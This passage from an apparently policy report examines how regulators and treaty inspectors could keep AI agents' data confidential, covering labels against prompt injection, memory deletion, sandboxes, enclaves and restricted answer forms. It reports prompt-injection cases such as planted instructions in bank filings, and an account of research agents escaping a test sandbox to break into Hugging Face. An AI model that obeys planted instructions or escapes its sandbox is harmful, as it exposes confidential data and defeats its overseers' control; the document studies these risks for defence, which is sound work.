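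So the labels stopped four attacks in 949 and cut the completed work by nearly half. The test was probably too easy for the version without labels, which would understate their benefit. Every version that Girrens and Wang compared planned before reading, so the results do not show how many attacks a plain agent would have let through. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, also left this set of attacks out of their own tests because leading models now resist it unaided. A briefing analyst that only reads and drafts should lose less work to the labels. Most of the blocked plans passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input, such as one that makes a payment, and the analyst would rarely do this.

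Kravchenko and colleagues try to recover the lost work. When their software blocks a step, it looks for an approved way to continue. An official might approve that exact message, or a temporary copy of the agent might read the risky document and return only fixed fields. In tests with three models on two sets of tasks, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and task set. In unprotected comparison runs, some with prompts that encouraged agents to follow instructions in documents, attacks succeeded 30% to 69% of the time. Without the search for approved routes, one model's completion rate on office tasks fell from nearly 90% to 35%. This is better evidence than SPA's that a body can have strict rules and still get most of its work done, although the result depends on staff labelling the data and approving the routes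 correctly.

Like other limits on access, these designs do not prevent wrong answers. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the second model to return an empty summary. A bank could likewise include an instruction in its filing telling the model to summarise it as unremarkable.

### When harmless records add up to a secret

All these rules depend on each record's own label, but a combination of records can be more sensitive than any one of them. Security specialists call this *aggregation*. Suppose a record in a regulator's files shows that the regulator has started asking a bank for daily cash figures, and a shared calendar shows a meeting with the central bank on Sunday. Many staff can see each of these, and each reveals little on its own. Together they suggest that the bank may be about to fail, and a leak could start a run on it.

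The labels described above miss this. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, combined data take the strictest label among their sources, so two low-sensitivity records produce a low-sensitivity result. The version with lists of readers has the same gap. If the whole department may read both records, it may also read the conclusion. A result never gets a stricter label than its sources' labels require unless someone adds a special rule.

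Checking permission at every request does not help either, because each check covers only one document, and the analyst is allowed to open both the cash request and the calendar. This is a serious problem for the briefing analyst, since its purpose is to find things that no single filing reveals. A stronger model will also find more of these connections, including ones its supervisors did not think of when they set the permissions.

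A regulator can still write rules for combinations it already knows to be dangerous. Kravchenko and colleagues' software can make a step depend on what the agent has already done, and a regulator could use a similar rule to block the calendar in any session where the agent has opened cash requests. Such rules cover only combinations that someone has foreseen. For others, it is probably safer to treat every briefing that draws on several firms as more sensitive than its sources, and to send it only to a short list of named officials. The same applies to the tables that the comparing model would use in a split design, since they combine many firms' figures. The Five Eyes guidance notes that such collections make agents attractive targets for attackers.

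### Does any serious task fit the Five Eyes rule?

The guidance's introduction says that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is stricter than any instruction so far. It also says never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

A few governance tasks pass. Sebi's tool for checking advertisements reads material that is already public, and the risk is low if a person looks at each flagged advertisement before anyone acts. Sebi's other application, InfoMerge, clearly fails because it reads customers' identity records and drafts summonses. The briefing analyst and the inspector fail because their material is confidential. Publishing the material would not always solve the problem, because an inspector that read only public code would still be doing high-risk work if its verdict decided whether a state had broken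 a treaty. Read literally, the rule allows some useful screening of public material and excludes most of the work for which a regulator or treaty body would want a capable model. A British agency helped to write the rule, yet it is hard to reconcile with the wish of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to become an "agentic regulator".

The agencies may not have meant the rule so literally. In the guidance's conclusion, they tell organisations to deploy agents gradually, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that others may follow. Much of their advice, such as requiring human approval for high-impact actions, would be of little use if agents never did high-impact work. The agencies also summarise the guidance differently. The announcement by the US agency CISA (2026) warns against broad access to sensitive data but leaves out the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while the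 Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions only low-risk tasks on its web page. The rule is probably best read as a starting point while security practices mature. A body that goes further should still record which task it is making an exception for, and why.

A regulator could also do some sensitive work without an agent. The guidance applies to systems that plan and take actions without continuous human intervention, and it distinguishes them from AI that only generates text. An ordinary program could select the filings and pass them to a model with no tools, which would return a draft to an official. This setup would probably fall outside the rule, and planted text could not make the model send a message or open another file. The model would still read the same secrets, so the regulator would have to protect the draft and the computer that produced it as carefully as the filings.

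## Keeping information from passing between sessions

Limits on what a model may read usually apply to one task at a time. If the briefing analyst reads forty banks' filings on Monday and can still open its notes on Tuesday, Tuesday's permissions no longer determine what information it can use. A session is one run of the system on one task, and *statelessness* means that nothing carries over from one session to the next.

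It is easier to make a language model forget than a person. Ordinary use does not change a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. A model can recall an earlier session only if other software stored text or data from it and gave it back. If nothing stores the prover's code, the AI inspector loses it when the session ends, while a human inspector would remember what they saw regardless of any agreement they had signed. A prover might therefore let an AI read all of its code but show a foreign engineer only a few chosen files.

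Clearing a system's memory between sessions also limits prompt injection. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which planted text enters an agent's memory and affects its behaviour in a later session. If the regulator reads each bank's filing in its own session and resets the system after each one, an instruction in one filing cannot reach the model that reads the next. Shumailov and colleagues add that a model without memory cannot treat a party differently because of earlier dealings. Rules about dangerous combinations of records also depend on resets. For example, blocking the calendar in any session where the analyst has opened cash requests achieves little if the analyst has notes on those requests from an earlier session.

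### Where traces survive

A session can leave traces in at least eight places. Some of the checks below use a *cryptographic fingerprint*, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.

| Place | How to clear it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, if someone trains on the session's data | Return to a copy saved before the training, or retrain without the data | Compare the weights' fingerprint with an earlier one |
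| Conversation history | Delete it and start the next session with an empty one | Examine everything the model receives when the next session starts |
| Memory files | Delete each file and every summary drawn from it, or give the model nowhere to write | Inspect the storage directly |
| Search indexes | Rebuild the index from the remaining records | Search the raw files for a marker planted earlier |
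| Caches of earlier computation | Let them expire, or restart the server | Watch the restart, or rely on the supplier's documents |
| Records held by outside tools | Delete them at each tool, or use only tools the body runs itself | Audit each tool's operator |
| Supplier's logs | Agree that the supplier keeps none, or wait for them to expire | Read the contract and any independent audit |
| Memory of the chips that run the model | Overwrite it or cut the power | Watch the machine power down |

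Session data is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) quotes draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which warns that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. A governance body should therefore forbid training on session data from the start. OpenAI does not train on data from its service for developers unless the customer opts in, but customers who cannot see the model's weights have to trust OpenAI on this.

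Using a single rented service can leave information in most of the places listed in the table. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. It keeps stored conversations and search indexes until the customer deletes them, and it may keep a cache on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's policy governs the data the tool receives.

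Customers can apply for *zero data retention*, under which the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after it responds. This does not cover every feature, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its software does not block the excluded features for these customers. If a programmer lets the inspector run code on Anthropic's machines, data from that run may stay there for up to 30 days. Anthropic may also keep material for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. If the inspector uses a fixed answer form, Anthropic stores the form itself for up to 24 hours after its last use, so a regulator should avoid naming a bank under investigation in the form's fields.

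An outsider can observe almost none of this, so a prover whose code goes to a rented model can rely only on the supplier's promises. This is a strong reason to run the inspector on a computer both sides can examine. However, Shumailov and colleagues noted in January 2025 that even the protected modes of leading AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee statelessness.

### Why deleting a record is not enough

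Many agents keep a long-term memory of summaries and short facts that the model writes for itself. This makes information much harder to delete, as Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) show in *Forget the Lineage*. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a small open model write the memory. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and assumed an attacker had every file and all the current keys.

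After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Databases often leave deleted text in unused parts of their files, and some search indexes only mark an entry as deleted. Encrypting each message with its own key and then destroying that key removed those leftovers. The attacker still recovered 67 secrets, because the model had copied them into summaries encrypted with separate keys.

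Ameur and colleagues fix this by computing each summary's encryption key from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote the summary. Once the system destroys one message's key, nobody can decrypt anything derived from that message, even in an old backup. With this scheme in place, the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

However, this also destroys summaries that merely drew on the same session. If a note draws on *f* messages and the body erases a random share *p* of all messages, the note's probability of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on 200 messages only 13%. In the experiment, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. If a regulator lets its analyst keep notes, it should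 have the analyst write many short ones, each about one firm, so that it can erase one firm's data without losing the rest.

Deleting a secret and everything derived from it may still leave enough information to work it out. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied each one. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse. They deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them. A model that received the surviving relevant records could still identify 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and model. In the most thorough clean-up, a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, although five well-chosen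 deletions would always have been enough to prevent recovery.

The assistants' own answers made the clean-up look much more successful than it was. In one memory design, an assistant using its normal search identified at most 11% of the secrets after the clean-up. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the surviving records directly, it identified 41% to 46%. An outsider who asks an assistant what it remembers is therefore partly testing how well it searches its records.

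Instructions to forget are even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that in most of the memory systems it tested, such a request changed nothing in storage, while one system deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in the middle of a session. An instruction to forget seemed to work when the researchers asked one ordinary question, but the agents always revealed the information when the researchers tried six different approaches. Removing the original text from the session did not help either, because the agent's own summary had paraphrased it. In one test, agents still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of cases without ever repeating its wording, so a search for the deleted words would have found nothing.

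Restarting the session works but repeats all the earlier steps. Yao and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes go back only part of the way. If unwanted material arrives at step τ of a session with *T* steps, everything before τ is clean, and the agent has to redo only *T* − τ + 1 steps. Suppose the analyst reads one filing per step, and the regulator learns that the 90th of 100 filings contained a planted instruction. The regulator can restore a copy of the session saved after the 89th filing, remove the instruction and have the agent redo eleven steps. This requires a saved copy from before the bad filing, and it cannot undo an email the agent has already sent.

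For most governance tasks, giving the model no lasting memory is simpler. The best case for deletion in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) is a model that starts every interaction from a clean state.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou published an audit in November 2026 of how five commercial assistants store and delete personal information. They invented two people and gave each about 83 personal attributes, such as an illness or a job, with unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. They revealed these details in ordinary conversations in June and July 2026. They then checked the memory page each assistant shows its users, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about every attribute separately. They also tried indirect requests, such as tasks that required the information.

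They did this under three memory settings. In one, they left all memory in place. In another, they deleted the chat history but kept the memories the assistant had saved separately. In the last, they deleted both and waited 48 hours before asking again.

When only the saved memories were in place, asking the assistants directly revealed more attributes than their memory pages showed, by an average of 21.2 percentage points, or about 18 of the 83 attributes. Gemini and Copilot showed their users no memories in this test but revealed many when asked.

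| Assistant | Extra attributes recovered by direct questions, beyond those visible (percentage points) | Answers that revealed an attribute after deletion (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 30.1 | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 34.9 | 10.4% |
| Claude | 0.0 | 2.1% |
| Replika | 9.6 | 15.4% |

The averages in the last column combine results that differed widely between systems. When the invented users had revealed their details without any mention of remembering, ChatGPT gave the right value in 35.0% of answers to direct questions before the saved memories were deleted and in 26.7% afterwards. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Claude's fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. Gemini's option to delete all saved memories was unavailable, so Jarin and colleagues could not test full deletion on it as planned.

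Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since attributes such as relationship status have few possible values. Comparing the results with accounts that never received the information would help settle this, and the survey of memory security describes another benchmark that makes this comparison. The audit also covered only two invented people and free consumer accounts. A regulator would more likely use a developer service without these memory features, and the audit does not show that such a service leaks. Still, its results suggest that pressing a delete button is weak evidence of deletion, and that staff should not put official secrets into a personal chat account.

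In the audit, the share of attributes Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% when the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". Documents that firms submit could contain the same phrases, by accident or by design. In a separate test of Gemini, which could send emails by itself, 59 of the attributes appeared in emails to outsiders at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in those sessions.

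### What a reset cannot erase

Even if the inspector is reset perfectly between sessions, the verifier keeps all of its yes-or-no answers, and many answers about the same code can together reveal far more than one. A stateless inspector cannot detect this because it has no record of what the verifier asked in earlier sessions. Software outside the model has to count the questions and stop them at an agreed limit.

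People can also carry information between sessions. An official who reads in Monday's briefing that a bank looks weak will still know it on Tuesday, and may write Tuesday's question with that in mind. Ordinary confidentiality rules have to cover this.

Old answers can also return as new input. If the regulator files each briefing in the archive the analyst reads, a planted instruction that distorted last year's briefing can affect this year's too, even though the reset worked as designed.

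### Keeping continuity and a record

Forgetting makes an AI system less useful to any body that monitors the same organisations for years. A stateless analyst cannot detect that a bank has restated its reserves three years running unless someone gives it all three years' filings, and a stateless inspector cannot tell that a developer has moved a forbidden function to another file since the last visit.

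Public bodies also have to explain their decisions. Public-records laws commonly require officials to keep the documents behind a decision, and a bank that challenges an investigation will want to know what the analyst read. The law firm Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) reports that US courts generally treat AI prompts, answers and logs like other electronic records, including when parties have a duty to preserve them. Rowstron's auditor raises a similar conflict because its signed record of what it read has to outlast the session.

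One remedy is for the institution to hold the records and supply the relevant ones at the start of each session. Officials can then read, correct and label what the model will receive. They should prefer original filings and simple figures to model-written prose, and trust a model's notes no more than the filings they are based on. They also need to consider what the records imply when combined, since Zhang and colleagues found that harmless-looking messages could reveal a deleted secret.

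Comparing new code with last year's is harder for the inspector, because the verifier may not hold the code and does not trust the prover to keep an unaltered copy. The prover could store last year's code while the verifier keeps only its fingerprint. At the next visit, the inspector would check that the stored code still matches the fingerprint before comparing it with the new version.

A *sealed log* preserves more detail because it records the whole session. No later session can read it, and people can open it only for an agreed reason, such as an appeal. AI suppliers have recently built something similar because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Many customers in regulated industries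 found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which customers can hold the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the logs and send any warnings to the customer. While it introduces this system, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary zero data retention.

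OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design, in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a warning. Either arrangement could suit a domestic regulator if it accepts that the supplier's software examines its logs. In a treaty inspection, even a brief warning sent to a company in one of the treaty states might be unacceptable. In that case, the two sides could each hold part of the key to the log, so that neither could open it alone. Destroying the key later would make every copy of the log unreadable, but nobody could rule out that someone had copied the key first.

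A fixed retention period limits how long a secret stays exposed, though a court can override it. Katten recounts that in May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even where privacy laws called for deletion. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed, as the law firm Jones Walker describes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The preservation order did not apply to developers with zero data retention, The Decoder reported, presumably because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

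A public body often has to keep some records, but it can keep different records for different periods. National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2026) advises organisations to decide what to keep based on a record's content rather than its format. They can generally delete drafts and exploratory prompts that do not inform a decision, but answers that staff rely on may count as business records.

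For the briefing analyst, the regulator could keep the question, the model version, a list of the filings the analyst read and the final briefing until the appeal period ends. The filings are already in the regulator's archive, so this record adds little new confidential information. A reviewer could rerun the analysis but might get a different result, as Rowstron's test with the wrong papers suggests. If the law requires an account of the original run, the regulator will also need a sealed log of the full session.

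The inspector can leave a smaller record. The verifier would keep each question and answer, along with fingerprints of the code and the program that examined it, and the prover would keep the code itself. Nobody can re-examine a disputed verdict after the prover deletes the code, so the two sides should agree on a deletion date before the first inspection.

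## Isolating the computer the model runs on

Limits on what a model reads and remembers work only if the computer enforces them. If the briefing analyst can break out of the software around it, its list of permitted filings no longer restricts what it reads. Whoever owns the computer can also usually copy whatever passes through its memory, even if the model keeps nothing. A body may therefore need isolation that stops the model from escaping, isolation that stops the owner from copying data, or both.

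A *sandbox* is software that runs a program separately from the rest of a computer and restricts which files and networks it can reach. A trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, instead protects the program from the machine's owner. An *air-gapped* machine is not connected to any outside network, and two parties that distrust each other can guard it together.

| Isolation | Who must be trusted | How a party checks it | What can get past it |
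|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | The machine's administrators and the makers of its software | Read the settings and try forbidden actions from inside | A software flaw, a wrong setting, a shared service left within reach |
| Enclave | The chip makers | Check a signed report of which program is running | Physical side effects such as timing, a compromised chip, secrets in the answer |
| Air-gapped machine under joint guard | Each side's own hardware and guards | Inspect the parts, watch the room, compare results | Disloyal staff, parts altered before installation, stray signals, secrets in the answer |

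### Software sandboxes

A sandbox protects everything outside it from the model, but the machine's administrators can still read whatever the model reads. A regulator can accept this for a briefing analyst on the regulator's own computers, where staff already handle the filings, but a developer could hardly accept it for an inspector running on the verifier's computers.

Staff can test a sandbox by trying forbidden actions from inside it, but a pass shows only that those attempts failed. Someone can also set up the sandbox incorrectly. thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a sandbox Anthropic used for testing had full internet access because of a miscommunication.

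The most serious known failure came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated.

The agents had access to parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it publishes. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, as the only customer content the agents accessed. They also read some operational records about search queries.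 OpenAI's technical report says the agents also accessed four private code repositories, and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The agents also used a customer's system at the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's own platform and isolation were not breached (Willison, 2026).

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It shut down the unreleased research model behind most of the activity and paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

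OpenAI is also cutting its research computers off from the internet, except for a short list of approved destinations. Risky code now has to run in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Two independent sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, so the code stays contained if one set fails. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that a sandboxed model can reach, and building tools to halt a test quickly.

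This was not a typical use of AI, because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and the test tasks called for hacking. A model summarising bank filings has much less reason to attack anything. But OpenAI probably has more security expertise than most regulators, and it has since put a model with "critical" hacking ability on general sale. A regulator should assume that any single layer of software can fail.

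In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that such a test should run on a machine completely cut off from the internet. The briefing analyst could be almost as isolated. It needs to receive filings and deliver a draft, and neither requires an internet connection if the regulator runs the model on its own machines.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The same filters could block an inspector looking for security flaws halfway through an inspection, which is another reason for an inspector to have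 its own model.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave encrypts the program's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. A regulator could therefore rent a computer from a cloud company without letting that company read the filings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which running a model this way reduced performance by less than 7%.

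An outsider can't see into an enclave either, and so needs another way to find out what is running there. *Remote attestation* provides a signed hardware report, which in simplified form is

σ = Sign(Hash(code), r)

Here Hash(code) is a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and r is a random number. The check works like this:

1. The verifier picks r and sends it to the enclave.
2. The chip computes the program's fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint and r together with a secret key protected by the hardware.
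3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which the chip maker vouches for.
4. The verifier confirms that r is the number it sent, so that the machine's owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
5. It compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved.

If all of this succeeds, the verifier knows that the approved program is running on a genuine chip, provided that the chip maker is honest and nobody has stolen the key. This doesn't show whether the program is any good, so both sides have to establish that beforehand by reading the code and testing the model.

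Enclaves also have a long history of *side-channel attacks*, in which an attacker works out a secret from physical effects of the computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. The machine's owner, whom the enclave is supposed to keep out, is in the best position to measure these effects.

### A model in place of a trusted third party

People who will not show each other their data often look for a neutral person they all trust. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a model instead, in a design they call a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*. The regulator's password check was one application. In a simpler example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. The conditions from the password check apply, and the model may answer only "first" or "second". The two people also agree on the permitted inputs, in this case two whole numbers.

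A separate enclave can check that each output is one of those permitted. Shumailov and colleagues also imagine an extreme hardware version. The parties would X-ray a chip built to run one published model and compare it with the blueprints. They would put the chip in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and switch off the power to erase its memory.

Cryptographers can already do some of this without a third party. *Secure multi-party computation* lets parties with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ compute an agreed result y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) without showing one another the inputs. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Cryptography is the better choice for the two rich people because these methods have precise definitions of security and proofs that rest on stated assumptions.

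However, someone has to write F as a circuit of simple logical operations. This is easy for "is x₁ larger than x₂?", but nobody knows how to do it for "does this code do what its documentation describes?" A language model can attempt that question, but running one under cryptographic protection is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment* cites a system that needs about five minutes for each word or part of a word from a fairly small model. The parties therefore give up a proof in exchange for a system that can answer the question. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting guarantees heuristic and weaker, and think this is partly unavoidable because ordinary language is too imprecise to define F exactly.

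They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model even then, on a problem that cryptography handles well. The model had to check whether a colouring of a network used three colours without giving any two connected points the same one, and it was right only 35% of the time. That score is long out of date, but their suggestion that the model write a program to check the colouring and let a separate enclave run it is still sensible, since the model often wrote correct code for this. An inspector could do the same for any part of its job that has an exact answer.

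In January 2025, enclaves were limited in size and awkward to manage. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, unlike protected processors, could not guarantee the confidentiality of data in their own memory, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses. Full attestation also requires the parties to share all the code involved, often including proprietary libraries and the model itself. In practice this restricts them to open models, and an adversary with a copy of the model has unlimited time to search for inputs that fool it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could inspect the private components and report on them, but this gives only what they call a soft guarantee.

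### Secrets in the answer

Duddu and He published the first full implementation of such an environment in September 2026. They ran three small open models of seven to nine billion parameters each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, both in protected mode. The system answered questions about one party's private document, found the categories that several parties' private lists had in common, and answered questions from a private database without revealing which records it had used.

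Duddu and He's most important finding for a governance body is that an enclave alone does not keep a document secret. The enclave stops the machine's owner from reading the document, but the model can still reveal its contents to anyone who can query it. They tested hostile questions optimised to extract the sensitive details, and indirect questions that led the model to describe a detail or spell it out. The table gives the share of answers that revealed a sensitive detail, including by paraphrase, with the range across the three models.

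| Task | Hostile questions, enclave alone | Hostile questions, added protections | Indirect questions, enclave alone | Indirect questions, added protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 49–66% | 2–5% |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 2–4% | 15–64% | 3–4% |
| Questions to a database | 80–100% | 0–3% | 67–100% | 1–5% |

The researchers added two protections. First, they trained each model to withhold sensitive details even as they disturbed its internal calculations in the way most likely to cause a leak. Second, another model, Qwen3-8B, read every answer before release and rewrote any that seemed to leak. The training provided most of the protection against hostile questions, but it sometimes increased leakage on indirect ones. For one model answering from the database, training raised leakage from 67% to 89%, and the second model's check then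 cut it to 5%.

These figures probably understate the leakage. Duddu and He used an automatic tool to mark names, places, dates and contact details as sensitive, and counted only those, so they call their results a lower bound. A trade secret in a developer's code would look different from a date in an encyclopedia article. They also used Qwen3-8B both to screen the answers and to judge whether the released answers leaked by paraphrase, so it could easily have missed the same disguised leak both times.

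The protections lowered scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Scores on the tasks themselves mostly stayed close to the original, but one model's score for finding common categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A body should therefore measure the loss on its own task rather than assume it will be as small as the drop on general tests.

Attestation took about a minute at start-up to fingerprint the model, then added at most 0.18% to the running time. Screening was much slower. A question about a document took two to three seconds to answer, another 8.6 seconds to check, and a further 29.4 seconds if the answer needed rewriting. This delay would hardly matter in an inspection that lasts days.

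Duddu and He closed two less obvious leaks. The time a model takes reveals how long its answer is, so they made it produce the same amount of text every time and then removed the padding. The records a system opens can reveal what someone asked, so their system reads the whole database for every question. An observer who saw which records were opened correctly guessed a relevant one 63% of the time with an ordinary search and 5% of the time with a full scan. The scan takes longer as the database grows, and they consider it impractical beyond 100,000 records, a limit that a large regulator's archive could easily exceed.

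The study excludes side-channel attacks on the hardware and assumes that everyone trusts Intel and Nvidia. A bank and its domestic regulator could probably accept both conditions, but two rival states could not.

### When neither side trusts the chips

The chip maker certifies the keys used to sign every attestation report, and a government may be able to compel the companies in its territory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with all of its own companies. Under that assumption, China and the United States would have little reason to accept reports signed by each other's chips.

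Inspecting the chips does not solve this. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only its chemical doping, without adding circuitry. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The draft's answer is to let each side rely on its own hardware and share only parts that are simple enough to inspect, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal from one optical fibre into two. Its purpose is to check how a state uses its AI data centres, for example whether it runs only approved models. The procedure has four stages:

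1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and send the verifier only fingerprints of it. The prover keeps the originals but can no longer alter them unnoticed.
2. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random and demands the originals behind them.
3. The originals go into an air-gapped room inside the prover's own facility, which contains at least three sets of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each set repeats the original computation to see whether it gives the recorded result, and then checks whether it broke the rules. An AI inspector could do this last part.
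4. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. The prover's equipment retransmits the result, which strips out any signal hidden in the light or its timing. Both sides receive a copy and can confirm that it matches what their own computers produced.

Random challenges reduce the work of verification because the verifier checks only a sample of the recorded jobs. If a fraction *f* of the jobs break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, assuming that each check works. With 1% of jobs in violation, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The same number of checks would almost certainly miss a single forbidden job among a million. The goal in the draft is to make cheating either likely to be caught or too small to matter, so whether this is good enough depends on how much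 harm one job can do.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add the numbers. The prover would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Without an exact match, the three sets of computers might produce different results even if nobody had cheated, and small unexplained differences could hide a message. A dishonest verifier could also make its computer fail on purpose and use the mismatch as a signal, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

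All of this depends on physical security. Guards or sensors would have to monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. The prover could insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and monitor one another. Inspectors would also take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory. These measures would not reliably catch a part altered before installation, which is one reason for comparing results from independently built machines.

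The draft leaves basic questions open, including how to install the equipment securely, power it, and tell a malfunction from an attempt to cheat. Many of the components exist, but nobody has built the whole system and tested it against attacks. The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the air-gapped room, so that no verifier's machine would need to handle the prover's secrets, but these proofs are still slow to generate. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 words and word parts, although with random sampling a verifier would need relatively few such proofs.

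A treaty body that only wants an AI inspector to read a developer's code could skip the network recording and build only the guarded room. This would be much cheaper and could probably be ready sooner. But the inspector would judge only the code the prover brought into the room, so the verifier would need other evidence that the same code runs in the data centre.

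## Choosing the form of the answer

An enclave or a guarded room can keep a prover's code from everyone outside it, but the inspector still has to report something to the verifier. The briefing analyst's work is also useless until an official reads it. The form of the answer limits both how much secret material can leave and what the reader can do with the answer. *Structured output* is an answer confined to a fixed set of values or fields, such as yes or no.

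### From one word to free prose

Five forms, from narrowest to widest, cover most of what a public body might want.

| Form | What an official can do with it | What it leaves out | What ordinary software can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Apply a rule agreed in advance, such as inspecting after every "no" | The reason, the seriousness and the location of the problem | The whole form, by blocking any answer not on the list |
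| Score | Rank firms and start with the worst | Why a firm scored badly | The range and the rounding |
| Fixed form | Send each finding to the right team, and compare firms or years | Anything the form's designers did not foresee | Every field, as long as none takes free text |
| Flagged passages with citations | Open the source and judge it | Passages the model passed over, and often how the flagged ones connect | That each passage exists where the model placed it |
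| Free prose | Follow an argument and weigh its doubts | Only what the model omits, which the reader may not notice | Length and links, but not meaning |

Ordinary software here means a program with no language model in it, so instructions planted in a document cannot change how it behaves. The AI auditor that Rowstron designed uses such a program to block any answer that is not one of four permitted words. The program cannot check whether a permitted answer is true.

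A regulator that supervises forty banks and has time for five inspections can use a score to decide where to start. But a score of 7 out of 10 might mean a probable small problem or an unlikely large one. A body should therefore test the scale on closed cases. If the analyst gives a group of banks an 80% chance of a reporting error, about 80% of them should turn out to have made one. Until someone has checked this, "low", "medium" and "high" are probably less misleading than a number out of 100, and they give the model less room to pass on secret information.

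On a fixed form, the model might select the bank's name and a type of concern from lists, then enter an amount and a page number. The form's designers will want to add a box for anything else, but if the model can write freely in that box, it can answer in prose again. A safer version lets the model tick "other" and give a page number, and an official then looks at the page.

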